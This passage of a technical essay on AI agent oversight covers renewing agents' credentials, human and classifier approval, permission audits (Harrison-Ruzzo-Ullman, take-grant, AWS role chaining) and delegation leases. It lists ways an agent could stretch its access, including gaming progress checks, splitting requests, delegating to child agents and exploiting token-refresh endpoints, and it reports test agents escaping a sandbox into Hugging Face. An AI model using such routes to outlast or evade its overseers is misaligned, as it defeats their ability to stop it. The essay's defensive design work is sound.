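| Does anyone still want the job done? | the person or system that ordered it | it could prolong a job that nobody needs |
| How far has the job got? | a comparison of the two databases | it could report whatever progress earns more time |
| Has anyone ordered a stop or raised an alarm? | the overseers' records | it could leave this out |

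The progress check is the hardest to keep independent. The agent writes to the new database, so it could raise a simple count of invoices by adding junk records. A check that compares the new records with the old database, which the agent can only read, is harder to game.

Calculating the new expiry also needs care. If the renewer adds an hour to the current expiry for each approved request, an agent that sends three requests at 09:40 may get until 13:00. To prevent this, each request has to name the expiry it would replace. After the first approval the expiry is 11:00, so the other two requests, which name 10:00, fail. The renewer should also turn away requests that arrive long before the expiry, or the agent could ask at once for another hour on top of the new one. With E for the current expiry, P for the length of an extension, b for the start of the job and C for the longest time it may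 take in total, the new expiry is

min(E + P, b + C).

If the invoice job may take three and a half hours in total, an extension granted just before 12:00 lasts only until 12:30.

A CB4A log entry records the decision, the permissions and lifetime granted, and the approver's identity or the word "auto". It distinguishes a refusal from a request that timed out. It holds only a fingerprint of the request, so the operator must store the request separately for investigators to read the agent's reason later. If the log is unavailable, the broker issues no credentials.

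The agent has to ask early enough for somebody to answer. CB4A gives a human approver five minutes to answer by default, but the token in its sample request lasts 60 seconds. A person's approval therefore has to cover a longer period than one token. For example, a person could approve work from 10:00 to 11:00, and the renewer could issue four 15-minute tokens. If the overseers decide at 10:20 to stop the agent, its current token expires at 10:30. If they stop paying attention, the agent loses access at 11:00.

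### Renewal up to a cap, fixed periods and fresh grants

Artis would let the agent renew its own token. Tokens last five minutes by default, and the agent can exchange one for a new five-minute token with the same permissions or fewer. The broker logs each renewal and refuses renewals beyond a set limit. This lets an agent finish a job of unpredictable length without waiting for anyone. If something goes wrong, overseers can revoke a single token, or every token belonging to an agent, a task or a chain of delegated work. Revocation is expected to take effect within 30 seconds.

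Artis doesn't say what the maximum should be. An eight-hour job would need at least 95 renewals of a five-minute token. An agent allowed that many renewals is no more limited than one holding a single eight-hour token, unless somebody revokes its access. Extra time gives an agent more power even if its permissions are frozen, since an agent that may delete invoices can delete far more of them in eight hours than in five minutes.

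A discussion among developers for the Ethereum blockchain led to a stricter proposal. *ERC-8370*, proposed by a user who posts as helmymekaoui-web, is a draft standard for agents that hold money on Ethereum. Each agent has a mandate that includes a spending limit, a list of permitted payees and an expiry. An agent can create child agents, but a child's limits can never be looser than its parent's. The mandate can also require a lease, which a guardian outside the agent has to keep renewing.

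When *ERC-8370*'s proposer tested the contract, it stored the lease setting but never checked it, and `renew()`, the function for extending a lease, didn't exist. The proposer explained that writing `renew()` raised a problem of principle, because every other limit in the design could only tighten. Even if only the guardian could use it, `renew()` would be the first function that relaxed anything.

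The proposer tentatively suggested fixing the length and number of periods, and therefore the final end date, when the agent is created. Each renewal moves the expiry forward by exactly one period and never past the end date, so it only uses up time that the agent received at the start. The guardian can approve or refuse the next period but can't choose a date. The proposer thinks a control system shouldn't judge whether an agent has done well enough to deserve a longer life. If an agent needs more than its maximum, somebody has to create a new agent with a fresh grant, which is a visible, dated decision.

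Each renewal postpones the date on which the agent would stop if the guardian did nothing, although the final end date stays the same. The earlier date is more useful for stopping an agent. Fixed periods still limit how much time a careless guardian can give away.

The proposer asked whether some real deployments need a maximum that people can revise, and whether letting the guardian answer even yes or no gives it too much discretion. The proposer was most worried about families of agents whose periods end at different times. Suppose a parent's period ends at 11:00 and its child's at 11:50. If the guardian refuses the parent more time, the child might continue for 50 minutes. Checking every ancestor's lease before each payment would close this gap. In the same tests, a spending limit of 100 allowed three generations to spend 300, because each child's count started from zero. A limit on renewals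 would fail in the same way if each new agent began with a full allowance, so in Artis's scheme the broker would have to count renewals for the whole task.

Hartman's draft requires a new grant each time an agent asks for more time. This lets the operator tighten the rules during a job, and an agent whose behaviour has changed may face a stricter check. But the draft doesn't limit how many requests in a row the broker can approve automatically, so an agent doing low-risk work could continue indefinitely, even though this looks like the strictest of these schemes.

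The difference shows when overseers stop paying attention. Suppose each design uses 15-minute periods, the job starts at 09:00 with an eight-hour maximum where one applies, and from 10:07 nobody reads or answers anything:

| Design | What each extension needs | When access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Self-renewal up to a maximum | a request from the agent | 17:00 |
| Fixed periods | a yes from the guardian | 10:15 |
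| Fresh grant by a person | a new approval | 10:15 |
| Fresh grant by an automatic rule | a request that fits the rule | never, until somebody changes the rule |

Self-renewal relies on overseers to notice trouble and act on it. It's reasonable when they would accept the agent running unattended for the maximum total time. For example, three renewals of a five-minute token allow 20 minutes. For longer jobs, someone outside can approve one hour at a time, and the agent can renew by itself within each approved hour.

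### A rule, a person or another model

Somebody or something has to decide on each request. CB4A divides requests into tiers:

| Tier | Requests | Who decides | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low-risk, authorised in advance and typical for the agent | a rule | in under 10 milliseconds |
| 2 | moderate-risk or unusual for the agent | a person | through a notification on their device, with refusal after five minutes by default |
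| 3 | high-risk, destructive or administrative | a person | after an extra identity check with a security key or similar device |

Automatic approval rules don't tire as human reviewers do, but an agent can learn which requests they accept. Hartman lists this as a threat because a hijacked agent could shape its requests to stay in the automatic tier. An agent seeking more time could ask for ten short extensions instead of one long one. CB4A chooses the tier based on the service, the action and the agent's usual pattern, and its criteria don't include how long the job has already run. An operator could add a time limit, for example by approving the first two hours automatically and sending later requests to a person.

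Hartman would have companies send each request to the agent's owner or the team responsible for it, rather than to a general queue, because they know what the agent is for. Requests that involve billing might go to the finance team, and requests at night to whoever is on call.

Another model can also decide whether to grant an extension. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Similarly, a model could read the job's record and judge whether the agent is still doing what somebody asked for, which a simple rule can't do.

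The model that decides on the request may make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both come from the same developer. The *ERC-8370* discussion raises a similar concern about related agents judging one another. The proposer built a gate that allows an action only if someone on the guardian's list has signed an approval. In a test, an agent signed an approval for its own action, and the gate rejected the approval although the signature was valid. But the proposer created the only approver on the list, so the test doesn't show how the gate would work with an independent judge.

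### Asking a person on another device

Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define a standard way to ask somebody for approval on their own phone. The standard, usually called CIBA, builds on OpenID Connect, a login system based on OAuth. An operator could use it for extensions like this:

1. The renewer sends the login server a request that identifies the person to ask and lists the permissions wanted.
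2. The server replies immediately with a reference number, then contacts the person in the background.
3. The person logs in on their phone and decides.
4. If the person approves, the renewer receives the tokens. Depending on how the operator registered it, it either checks the server repeatedly, waits for a notice and then collects the tokens, or has the server send them directly.

The renewer should send the request, rather than the agent's own program, because CIBA lets the server return a refresh token along with the access token. If the agent received the refresh token, one approval on a phone could let it renew its access until the token expired or somebody revoked it.

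CIBA's `requested_expiry` field sets how long the request stays open, not how long access lasts. CIBA has no standard field for how much more time the agent wants. The renewer could put the amount in the short message that the person sees, or the operator could add a field for it, which the standard allows.

The CIBA standard's examples include a bank teller identifying a customer and a shopper approving a payment at a till. In both, the person is taking part in the transaction and expects the prompt. An agent's request may arrive hours after the person started the job, when they have forgotten the details. CIBA lets a server require a secret code, known only to the user, before it sends a prompt. This would prevent an agent from flooding somebody's phone with prompts, but the person would have to enter the code each time, which is impractical for unattended work. If the agent stored the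 code, the code would no longer limit how many prompts it could send.

### How often people approve agents' requests

Anthropic's account of how it contains Claude reported that Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. Because most commands are harmless, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, so Anthropic also tested whether people notice harmful ones.

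One study hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

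These results may exaggerate the difference. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making its own classifier the default. But the results do suggest that a person adds little as a second check on this kind of prompt, since the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed.

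Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. A model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12 per cent of attacks designed to fool it, and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it.

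Frequent prompts also lead people to remove the check. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that nobody can start a large task and walk away if the agent needs permission for every command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that turns off all the prompts, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. According to the August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts.

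None of these studies measured decisions about time. An extension request is in some ways more like a plan that an agent submits before it starts work than like a command prompt. Requests and plans are both less frequent than command prompts and ask the person to think about the whole job. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, but they may do so because they would prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a job that should end.

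An extension is also harder to judge than a command. Most of the testers approved the dangerous command even though it was on their screens. Someone who approves another hour is approving actions that the agent hasn't chosen yet. They can assess at most whether the job is still wanted, whether its progress is plausible, and whether the agent has behaved properly so far.

An eight-hour job with hourly approvals needs seven extensions, far fewer than the 50 prompts after which the testers did worst. But somebody responsible for 20 such agents would receive 140 requests a day. Hartman suggests limiting how many requests each agent can send, flagging unusual patterns and pausing approvals after a run of them. Hartman also suggests sending approvers harmless requests that look suspicious, to check that they're paying attention. The draft reports no tests of these measures and acknowledges that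 technical controls can't fully solve the problem. Sending fewer requests is probably more reliable. Anthropic reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent by letting the agent work freely inside a sandbox that limits file and network access.

### Can the agent talk its way to more time?

CB4A's first tier decides automatically and ignores the agent's stated reason, so a persuasive reason has no effect. In the second tier, the person's notification includes the reason, so a hijacked agent can still try to persuade that person. Hartman's conclusion that persuasive reasons pose no remaining risk if developers follow the specification therefore holds only for the first tier.

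Anthropic describes a similar weakness in Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox can allow a command to run without the sandbox's limits. That process may make an exception because of a persuasive prompt planted by an attacker or a click from a tired user. The first version of Claude Cowork avoided this because none of its components could grant exceptions. An operator can apply the same approach to time limits by setting a final deadline that no approver can move.

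Within that deadline, the approver should see the renewer's facts before the agent's explanation. A useful notification might show that the job was expected to take two hours, has run for five, has had four extensions, and has moved 61 per cent of the invoices to the new database. The renewer can also compare the agent's earlier estimates with what happened. If an agent has asked for "ten more minutes" six times, its estimates are poor, even if each was sincere.

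Planted instructions can also sway a model that reads the agent's reason for wanting more time. Showing the model only the renewer's records avoids most of this risk, although the agent influences some of those records too, such as the log of its own actions.

Repeated refusals shouldn't make approval easier. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode asks the user to decide. That's sensible for a coding tool, where the classifier may be wrong and the user wants to continue. But if an extension system worked this way, an agent could send three hopeless requests to get past a strict model and reach a person who might be tired and approve one. It would be safer to let the job end and leave the owner to restart it.

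### Silence as refusal

A request for more time may go unanswered because the approver is asleep, the notification failed, or someone blocked it. The renewer can't distinguish these cases. Counting silence as refusal rather than approval prevents an agent or an attacker from gaining time by blocking the notification.

OpenAI is moving towards this default for its own tests. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes monitors that check models' reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the paged staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system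 to end evaluations if nobody responds to the page within a short time.

If the notification and the investigation each take the full half hour, the agent can continue for an hour after the monitor detects a problem. The procedure also depends on an alert, so if the monitor misses the behaviour, the evaluation continues without anybody confirming that it should. An expiring permission ends access even when nobody has noticed anything wrong, so the two methods work well together.

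If silence counts as refusal, jobs may stop overnight because their owner is asleep, and an attacker who disables the approval system could stop many agents at once. During an outage, CB4A continues to approve low-risk requests automatically and refuses the rest. It can also pass an unanswered request to a manager or a backup. This is compatible with refusal by default as long as the old expiry stands in the meantime. In an emergency, two people together can override the broker's policy, for 30 minutes by default, and somebody must review the decision afterwards.

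### Saving progress so that refusal costs little

An approver who has to choose between granting another hour and throwing away six hours' work will usually grant the hour, even with doubts about the agent. The invoice agent can avoid forcing that choice by recording after each batch the last invoice it copied. If the renewer refuses, the next run starts from that point and repeats at most one batch. Some operations, such as a half-finished payment, need separate handling.

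How often to save depends on how long saving takes and how often the agent stops without warning. Suppose each save takes q minutes, the agent saves every k minutes, and it stops unexpectedly once every M minutes on average. Each stop loses about k/2 minutes of work, so the share of time lost is roughly

q/k + k/(2M),

which is smallest when k = √(2qM). If saving takes half a minute and stops come every eight hours, the best interval is about 22 minutes and the cost is under 5 per cent. An expiry costs even less, because the agent knows when it is coming and can save just before it. It has to do this while its credential still works, in a place that the next run can read.

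Saved files can also carry a problem into the next run. Anthropic warns that an agent reloads any instructions planted in its stored memory or working files each time it starts. If the renewer refused because the agent was behaving strangely, somebody should check the saved files before another run uses them. Checking is much easier if the agent saved only the last invoice number than if it saved several pages of notes.

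## Indirect routes by which an agent regains renewal power

Refusing an extension request stops an agent only if the agent has no other way to get more time. An agent with no refresh token and no influence over the renewer may still have an ordinary permission, granted for its work, that it can use to get a fresh credential. Any sequence of permitted steps that ends in a fresh credential is a renewal path.

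An agent can regain renewal power indirectly without breaking any technical rule. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies agents whose technical permissions are wider than their assigned work, in settings with no stolen credentials or bypassed controls. Written assignments divide resources among the agents, but only review and convention enforce them. To find out whether an agent can renew its access, an operator therefore has to check what the platform allows, which may be much broader than the agent's assigned work.

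### Permissions that can restore access

| Permission | How access can outlast the agent's token | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tokens or keys | the new key may expire later than the token used to create it, or never | deny the permission, or make the server cap each new credential at the expiry of the one that requested it |
| Create accounts | the new account has its own login | let only an outside administrator create accounts, and disable the agent's accounts when its access ends |
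| Edit deployment pipelines | a pipeline, the automated steps that test and release software, runs with its own credentials | require another person's approval for changes, and run the agent's tests without credentials |
| Edit access policies | the agent can add itself to the list of permitted callers | reserve policy changes for administrators |
| Schedule jobs | a job can run after the token expires, under an account that doesn't | make scheduled jobs expire with the agent that created them |
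| Start or instruct other agents | the other agent may have a fresh lease | end its lease no later than the first agent's |
| Edit records that the renewer consults | the renewer may extend access because of a false entry | let the agent only read those records |

The last row covers changes that look like normal work. In one case from *Permitted but Unauthorized*, an agent raises the severity of its own incident, which is within its assignment, and so takes a shared slot away from another agent. If a renewer gave more time to severe incidents, an agent could extend its access by doing the same.

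Operators can also watch for changes, but an alert arrives after the change has taken effect. Elastic's *AWS IAM Assume Role Policy Update* is a detection rule for Amazon's cloud that reports edits to the policy controlling who may use a role, a kind of identity that programs can adopt. The rule has a low severity rating and reports an edit only if it hasn't seen that combination of account, user and role before. That suits a company whose administrators often edit these policies. An agent should never edit them, so an operator would want an urgent alert every time one does.

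### Why no audit works for every system

Permissions change as people and programs use them. For example, one command shares a file, and another creates an account that can share more files. An auditor has to work out whether any sequence of such changes could let the agent renew its own access.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question for protection systems in general. They represent a system as a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A starting table is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a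 cell that didn't already have it.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it is safe. Their proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A chain of subjects represents the tape, and rights record the symbols and the machine's current state. Commands carry out the machine's moves and create a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. A particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict, for every machine, whether it will.

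An auditor usually asks a narrower question, such as whether an agent can gain the right to renew one particular token. Harrison and colleagues argued that their result also covered questions about a single object. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects a mistake in that argument and shows that the narrower question is also undecidable.

Safety is decidable for some restricted systems. One kind allows each command only a single operation, which is too limited for real use, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two. Another kind has no commands that create subjects or objects, but deciding safety there probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

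For an agent's operator, this means that no tool can correctly determine, for every company's access rules, whether the agent can renew its access. Harrison and colleagues pointed out that a particular system may still be easy to prove safe. They compared the problem with checking programming-language grammars for ambiguity. No algorithm can do this for every grammar, but passing a certain test proves a grammar unambiguous, though a grammar that fails may be unambiguous too. An audit can likewise prove that an agent cannot renew its access if the agent passes, while a failure calls for a closer look.

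Harrison and colleagues also advised removing trusted subjects from the table before testing it, because an owner can always give a right away. For an agent, the trusted subjects include the renewer and its human overseers. If they stay in the table, every design with an outside renewer fails the test, because the renewer's job is to give the agent credentials.

### The take-grant model

The take-grant model limits how rights can spread, which makes the safety question much easier. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security*, gave a method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the system. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes the system as a graph in which an arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has over y. Only four rules can change the graph:

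- Take: if x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y has over something else.
- Grant: if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has over something else.
- Create: x can make a new subject or object, with any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up rights that it has.

An agent that can read a server's stored keys has something like the take right over that server. An administrator who can assign permissions to the agent has something like the grant right over the agent.

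Snyder's sharing test determines whether a right could reach somebody if everyone cooperated. An agent with an outside renewer always fails this test, because the renewer can grant it the right. Snyder's theft test determines whether somebody could get the right without any of its original holders granting it. Snyder proves that a subject without the right can steal it exactly when the subject could gain the take right over one of the holders. Applying the theft test to an agent means finding out whether the agent could ever read the renewer's secrets or act as the renewer.

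The theft test assumes that everyone except the holder cooperates, so the auditor should remove trusted administrators before running it. A holder may also help by accident. In one of Snyder's examples, the theft succeeds only because the holder gives the thief access to a third party. In the same way, an administrator might share a backup folder with an agent, forgetting that it contains the renewer's key.

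Snyder also shows how to find the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to spread. This helps an operator decide which renewal paths to close first. Closing a path that the agent can follow alone is more urgent than closing one that also requires an engineer to approve a harmful change.

The four rules can't express the conditions that real permissions often have, such as an expiry time or a permitted network address. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, concludes that an extended version of the model can be used to find security flaws in existing systems.

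### A simple audit

An operator can check an agent for renewal paths without modelling every rule:

1. List everything that the agent can hold or use at any point in the job.
2. Add whatever those things allow it to issue, alter or instruct.
3. Repeat step 2 for each new item until nothing new appears.
4. Look through the finished list for whatever issues the agent's own credentials, and for any other source of credentials that would outlast them.

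If R₀ is the list from step 1, each pass produces

Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ {x : something in Rᵢ can issue, alter or instruct x}.

The audit ends when a pass adds no new items (Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ). Every earlier pass adds at least one, so auditing a system with N items takes at most N passes.

If the agent can create accounts, the list could grow forever. The auditor can avoid this by using a single entry for all the accounts the agent might create, and listing in it every permission the agent could give any of them.

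Step 1 should cover more than the agent's settings file. *CreepScope* (2026), which measures the permissions agents keep after using them, suggests also checking active tokens, delegated credentials and cached sessions. It compares policies that let permissions accumulate with one that withdraws them after each call. Even under the withdrawal policy, the auditor should list the permissions from every step of the job, because an agent might edit a setting in one step and benefit from it three steps later.

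Some steps need two things at once, such as a password and an approved device. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) accounts for such requirements when it calculates an agent's reach, which it defines as the smallest set that contains what the agent starts with and everything it can obtain through registered conversions. A conversion counts only when all its inputs are already in the set. An auditor can treat a login the same way, adding the account only when both the password and the device are in the set.

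The audit deliberately overestimates what the agent can do. It ignores approvals, timing and the chance that somebody withdraws a permission along the way, so it may find a path whose links never work together in practice. But if the list of permissions is complete and the renewer doesn't appear in the result, no sequence of permitted steps leads to it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) uses reachability between agents as a cautious screening test in the same way.

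### A coding agent before and after one change

Suppose a coding agent uses 15-minute tokens from an outside renewer. It can write code to its own branch, a separate copy of the project, which the company tests on a machine with no credentials. The agent can also edit the pipeline settings, which control what the deployment job does. That job uses a role that can update every service the team runs, including the renewer.

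```
agent ──> branch ──> test machine
agent ──> pipeline settings ──> deployment job ──> deployment role
deployment role ──> website
deployment role ──> renewer
```

Each arrow means that whoever controls the item on the left can issue, alter or instruct the item on the right. The table shows what each pass adds, first with the original permissions and then after the company stops the agent from editing the pipeline settings.

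| Pass | Original permissions | Agent can't edit pipeline settings |
|---|---|---|
| Start | agent | agent |
| 1 | branch, pipeline settings | branch |
| 2 | test machine, deployment job | test machine |
| 3 | deployment role | nothing new |
| 4 | website, renewer | |
| 5 | nothing new | |

With the original permissions, the agent reaches all eight items, including the renewer. After the change it reaches three and can still write and test code.

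If the company had instead stopped the deployment role from updating the renewer, the renewer would no longer be on the list. The deployment role would be, though, and the deployment job gets a new credential for that role each time it runs. The agent's own token would expire on schedule, but instructions the agent had put in the pipeline would keep running under the role. Step 4 therefore includes a search for other sources of credentials as well as the agent's own issuer.

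The graph leaves out the engineer who decides whether to merge the agent's branch into the main code, because the company trusts that engineer. Repeating the audit with the engineer included is still worthwhile. The deployment job runs build scripts from the merged code, so a harmful change that the engineer missed could use the deployment role to alter the renewer. If the company also removes that role's power over the renewer, a missed change could still expose the role and the website, but not the renewer.

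The audit's result holds only for the permissions the auditor examined. Someone who later gives the deployment role a new permission may not consider how this affects the agent, so the operator should repeat the audit whenever permissions change.

### Roles that could assume themselves

In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program can get temporary credentials by assuming a role, and each role has a trust policy that lists who may assume it. Until 2022, a role could also assume itself without being on that list if its other permissions allowed it, perhaps through a broad wildcard. A program using such a role could therefore renew its credentials in one step. An administrator who read only the trust policy would have missed this, and the policy's conditions didn't apply when a role assumed itself.

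AWS's *Announcing an update to IAM role trust policy behavior* explains that a role can now assume itself only if its trust policy allows it and the role meets any conditions in that policy. AWS notes that this prevents anyone from extending a temporary credential without an explicit grant that administrators can trace.

About one role in a million relied on the old behaviour. AWS initially exempted those roles from the change, then in June 2023 began removing the exemption from roles that hadn't used it for 90 days. A role that kept using the exemption could keep it, so an auditor of an old account should check the logs for an `explicitTrustGrant` value of false, which AWS records for each such use.

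The trust policy may also name the whole AWS account instead of individual roles. The role can then assume itself if its other permissions allow it.

AWS found that almost all programs that requested a role they already had did not need to, so most operators should lose nothing by removing the permission. Some systems used it to obtain narrower permissions for particular tasks. For these, AWS recommends a second role that can't assume the first. Another option is a condition that only the original credentials meet, so that a second attempt to assume the role fails. As a stopgap, an administrator can add an explicit denial to the trust policy.

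AWS also limits role chaining, in which a program uses one role's credentials to assume a different role. According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, a chained session lasts at most an hour, while an administrator can let an ordinary role session last up to 12 hours. But the limit applies to each session separately, so the lifetimes along a chain add up. If role A can assume B, B can assume C, and C can't assume anything, an agent with r minutes left in A has at most r + 120 minutes. If C can assume A, the agent can go round the loop indefinitely in one-hour sessions. The audit would find this loop because C can issue credentials for A, the role the agent started with. The operator can restore the limit by removing one role's permission to assume the next.

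The one-hour limit and the role's maximum session length don't apply to the credentials that an Amazon virtual machine gets for its attached role. Shortening that maximum therefore doesn't limit how long an agent on the machine can keep its access.

### Leases for agents started by agents

An agent may also be able to prolong its work by starting another agent. If every new agent gets a one-hour lease, a parent whose lease ends at 11:00 can start a child at 10:55, which can start another agent just before 11:55, and so on indefinitely.

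Common software for building agents doesn't prevent this by default. Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of these widely used frameworks narrows authority when one agent delegates to another. They also found that the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules provide short-lived tokens that work on only one server, but the rules don't require narrower permissions at each handover.

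The lease issuer can prevent this with the cap that Ganesan puts on delegated mandates, giving each child an expiry of

min(parent's expiry, requested expiry).

The whole family then stops by 11:00. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proves a similar result for permissions. In its model, a delegated lease never exceeds its parent, so every chain leads back to a root lease whose limits cover all the agents below it. The proof requires the software that checks each action to have accurate enough information about what that action could affect. The paper shows that strengthening the other assumptions can't make up for a failure of this one.

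The issuer also needs accurate records of each agent's parent to apply the expiry rule. If an agent's comment triggers a workflow that starts another agent, the platform should record which run triggered the workflow and apply that run's expiry, instead of treating the workflow as a new job. A person who needs the work to continue can approve a new job.

The issuer should check a child's lease before issuing it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) treats a child grant wider than its parent's as dangerous even before the child uses it, because the authority already exceeds what the user approved. Like Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, it also cancels every grant below a revoked one. Without that rule, if overseers stop a coordinating agent at 10:20, its workers could keep running until 11:00, even if all the leases have the right expiry.

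One way to enforce this is with a macaroon, a token whose holder can add restrictions but can't remove them. Surapani and colleagues describe a coordinating agent that adds a time limit, a use limit or a task identifier to its token before passing it to a sub-agent. The receiving service must support these restrictions, though. If it ignores an added time limit, the sub-agent keeps its access for as long as the original token allows.

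Operators can also restrict whether an agent may delegate at all. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes meta-permissions, which govern what an agent may grant to others. An agent that can't judge whether another is trustworthy may need an outside verifier to approve the transfer. An operator could also let an agent start at most three others and refuse any request for a later expiry. Limiting the number of agents is useful even when the expiry is correct, because 20 agents can do much more than one before their credentials expire.

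### Token-refresh endpoints within an agent's reach

In June 2026, agents under test at OpenAI gained administrator credentials through a flaw in an internal server they were allowed to use. The flaw was in the server's token-refresh endpoint, a web address for exchanging tokens. An audit of only the permissions the server was supposed to enforce would have missed this path.

OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, it also made three changes:

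- It removed a credential that many research workloads shared from new workloads.
- It blocked the vulnerable addresses on the server.
- It restricted the types of request that agents could send there.

It reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops the server software. NCSC-NL (2026), the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, lists a weakness in refresh-token validation among the problems JFrog has since fixed.

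Giving each run its own credential instead of a shared one also lets overseers stop that run without stopping the others, and makes it easier to tell from the server's log what the run did.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) recommends blocking every route that a client never uses. A program that only downloads software packages has no reason to contact the server's administration, configuration or token-refresh addresses. An agent with an outside renewer doesn't need the refresh address, so the operator can accept refresh requests only from the renewer. This doesn't affect the agent's normal work, and it blocks direct attempts to exploit undiscovered flaws at that address. If the server itself fails, its own settings may not enforce the block, so a separate firewall or gateway should refuse the requests.

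Blocking an address doesn't protect the rest of the server. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the next day agents used a different flaw in the same server software to begin the escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in. GitLab recommends limiting a package server's outbound connections to the registries it needs, so that an agent that takes over the server can't go much further. It also suggests alerts for any call to an administration address, which should stand out from the server's usual short connections and small downloads.

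An operator can allow for unknown flaws by repeating the audit as if the agent could take over any service it can contact. The auditor then counts everything those services can issue, alter or instruct as within the agent's reach, even if they don't offer those functions to the agent. In the coding example, the server that stores the agent's branch probably stores the pipeline settings too. If so, the agent can again reach all eight items, even though it no longer has permission to edit those settings.

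To pass this stricter audit, the company could move the deployment settings to a server that the agent can't contact and give the server storing the agent's branch no control over them. OpenAI plans similar separation at the network level. It is adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries, and it is monitoring changes to identities and permissions across its research systems.

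Few companies could meet this standard for every service their agents use. The renewer is a better place to start, because it has one job and needs few connections. An operator can run it on its own server, with its own administrator accounts, and keep its code out of the pipeline that deploys the agent's work.

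## Who controls the renewer, and what happens when it fails

A renewer on its own server still has a login, and some people can change its settings. Anyone who controls the login or the settings can restore an agent's access. Some system must also issue and renew the renewer's login, and someone has to administer that system.

Suppose an agent uses 15-minute tokens. The chain behind them might be:

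1. A renewal service issues the agent's tokens.
2. The cloud platform gives that service a new login certificate every day.
3. Two engineers can change the service's code, and a third administers the cloud account.
4. The engineers log in with passwords and phones, and the company's help desk can reset both.

A caller who tricks the help desk could take over the agent's renewals. Putting another service in charge of the renewer would not remove this risk, because that service would have its own login and administrators.

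In practice the chain ends at something the overseers decide to trust. They can use the permissions audit to check that the agent can't reach any link before that point. An agent that handles help-desk tickets, for example, shouldn't be able to reset an engineer's password.

A renewal service can usually renew its own login without much risk. It runs fixed code and doesn't read web pages or choose its own actions, so nothing would lead it to keep itself running against the overseers' wishes. If a person had to renew the login every week instead, one forgotten renewal would stop every agent that depends on the service.

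### Where the chain can end

| End of the chain | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One person who confirms each job | jobs that continue because nobody is watching | the person must be reachable and attentive, and a thief with their login can approve anything |
| A hardware key | copying the key | somebody must guard the device and a spare |
| Two people who must both approve | one person's mistake or stolen login | more staff and slower approvals |
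| A separate organisation | the operator's own staff lifting the limit under pressure | dependence on that organisation's security and uptime |

A hardware key ends the chain at a person only if that person has to touch it before it signs. If it signs whatever the renewal server sends, the chain continues to whoever controls the server.

Keeping two people on duty around the clock is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so one post takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and two posts take 8.4, before holidays and illness. A company can avoid most of this expense by requiring two people to extend a job but only one to stop it. Jobs then end overnight if nobody extends them.

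A separate organisation is harder for the operator's staff to overrule, but the operator has to trust it with the credentials. Hartman, whose CB4A draft covers brokers run as a hosted service, calls the provider the "trust anchor" and lists other drawbacks: each new credential takes an extra network trip, the provider has to keep its customers' vaults apart, and some laws restrict which countries may hold the credentials.

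### When the model's supplier runs the vault

Anthropic's Managed Agents keep service credentials in a vault outside the sandbox, and OpenAI offers developers a similar vault. A developer stores a user's tokens in the vault and attaches it to a session. If the tokens include a refresh token, the company running the vault uses it to replace expired access tokens.

The vault is outside the governed system in the sense that the agent can't read it. Pluto Security, a security firm that tested Anthropic's hosted service in 2026, tried to get around the network controls from inside the sandbox by removing the proxy settings, opening direct connections and trying the cloud's metadata address. Every attempt failed. But the firm found that one API key gave access to every agent and session in a customer's workspace, with no way to limit what different people could do. An agent that found this key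 could presumably start a new session with the same vault attached. OpenAI offers restricted keys with separate permissions for reading and changing vaults, so an operator can at least prevent programs from changing stored credentials when they don't need to.

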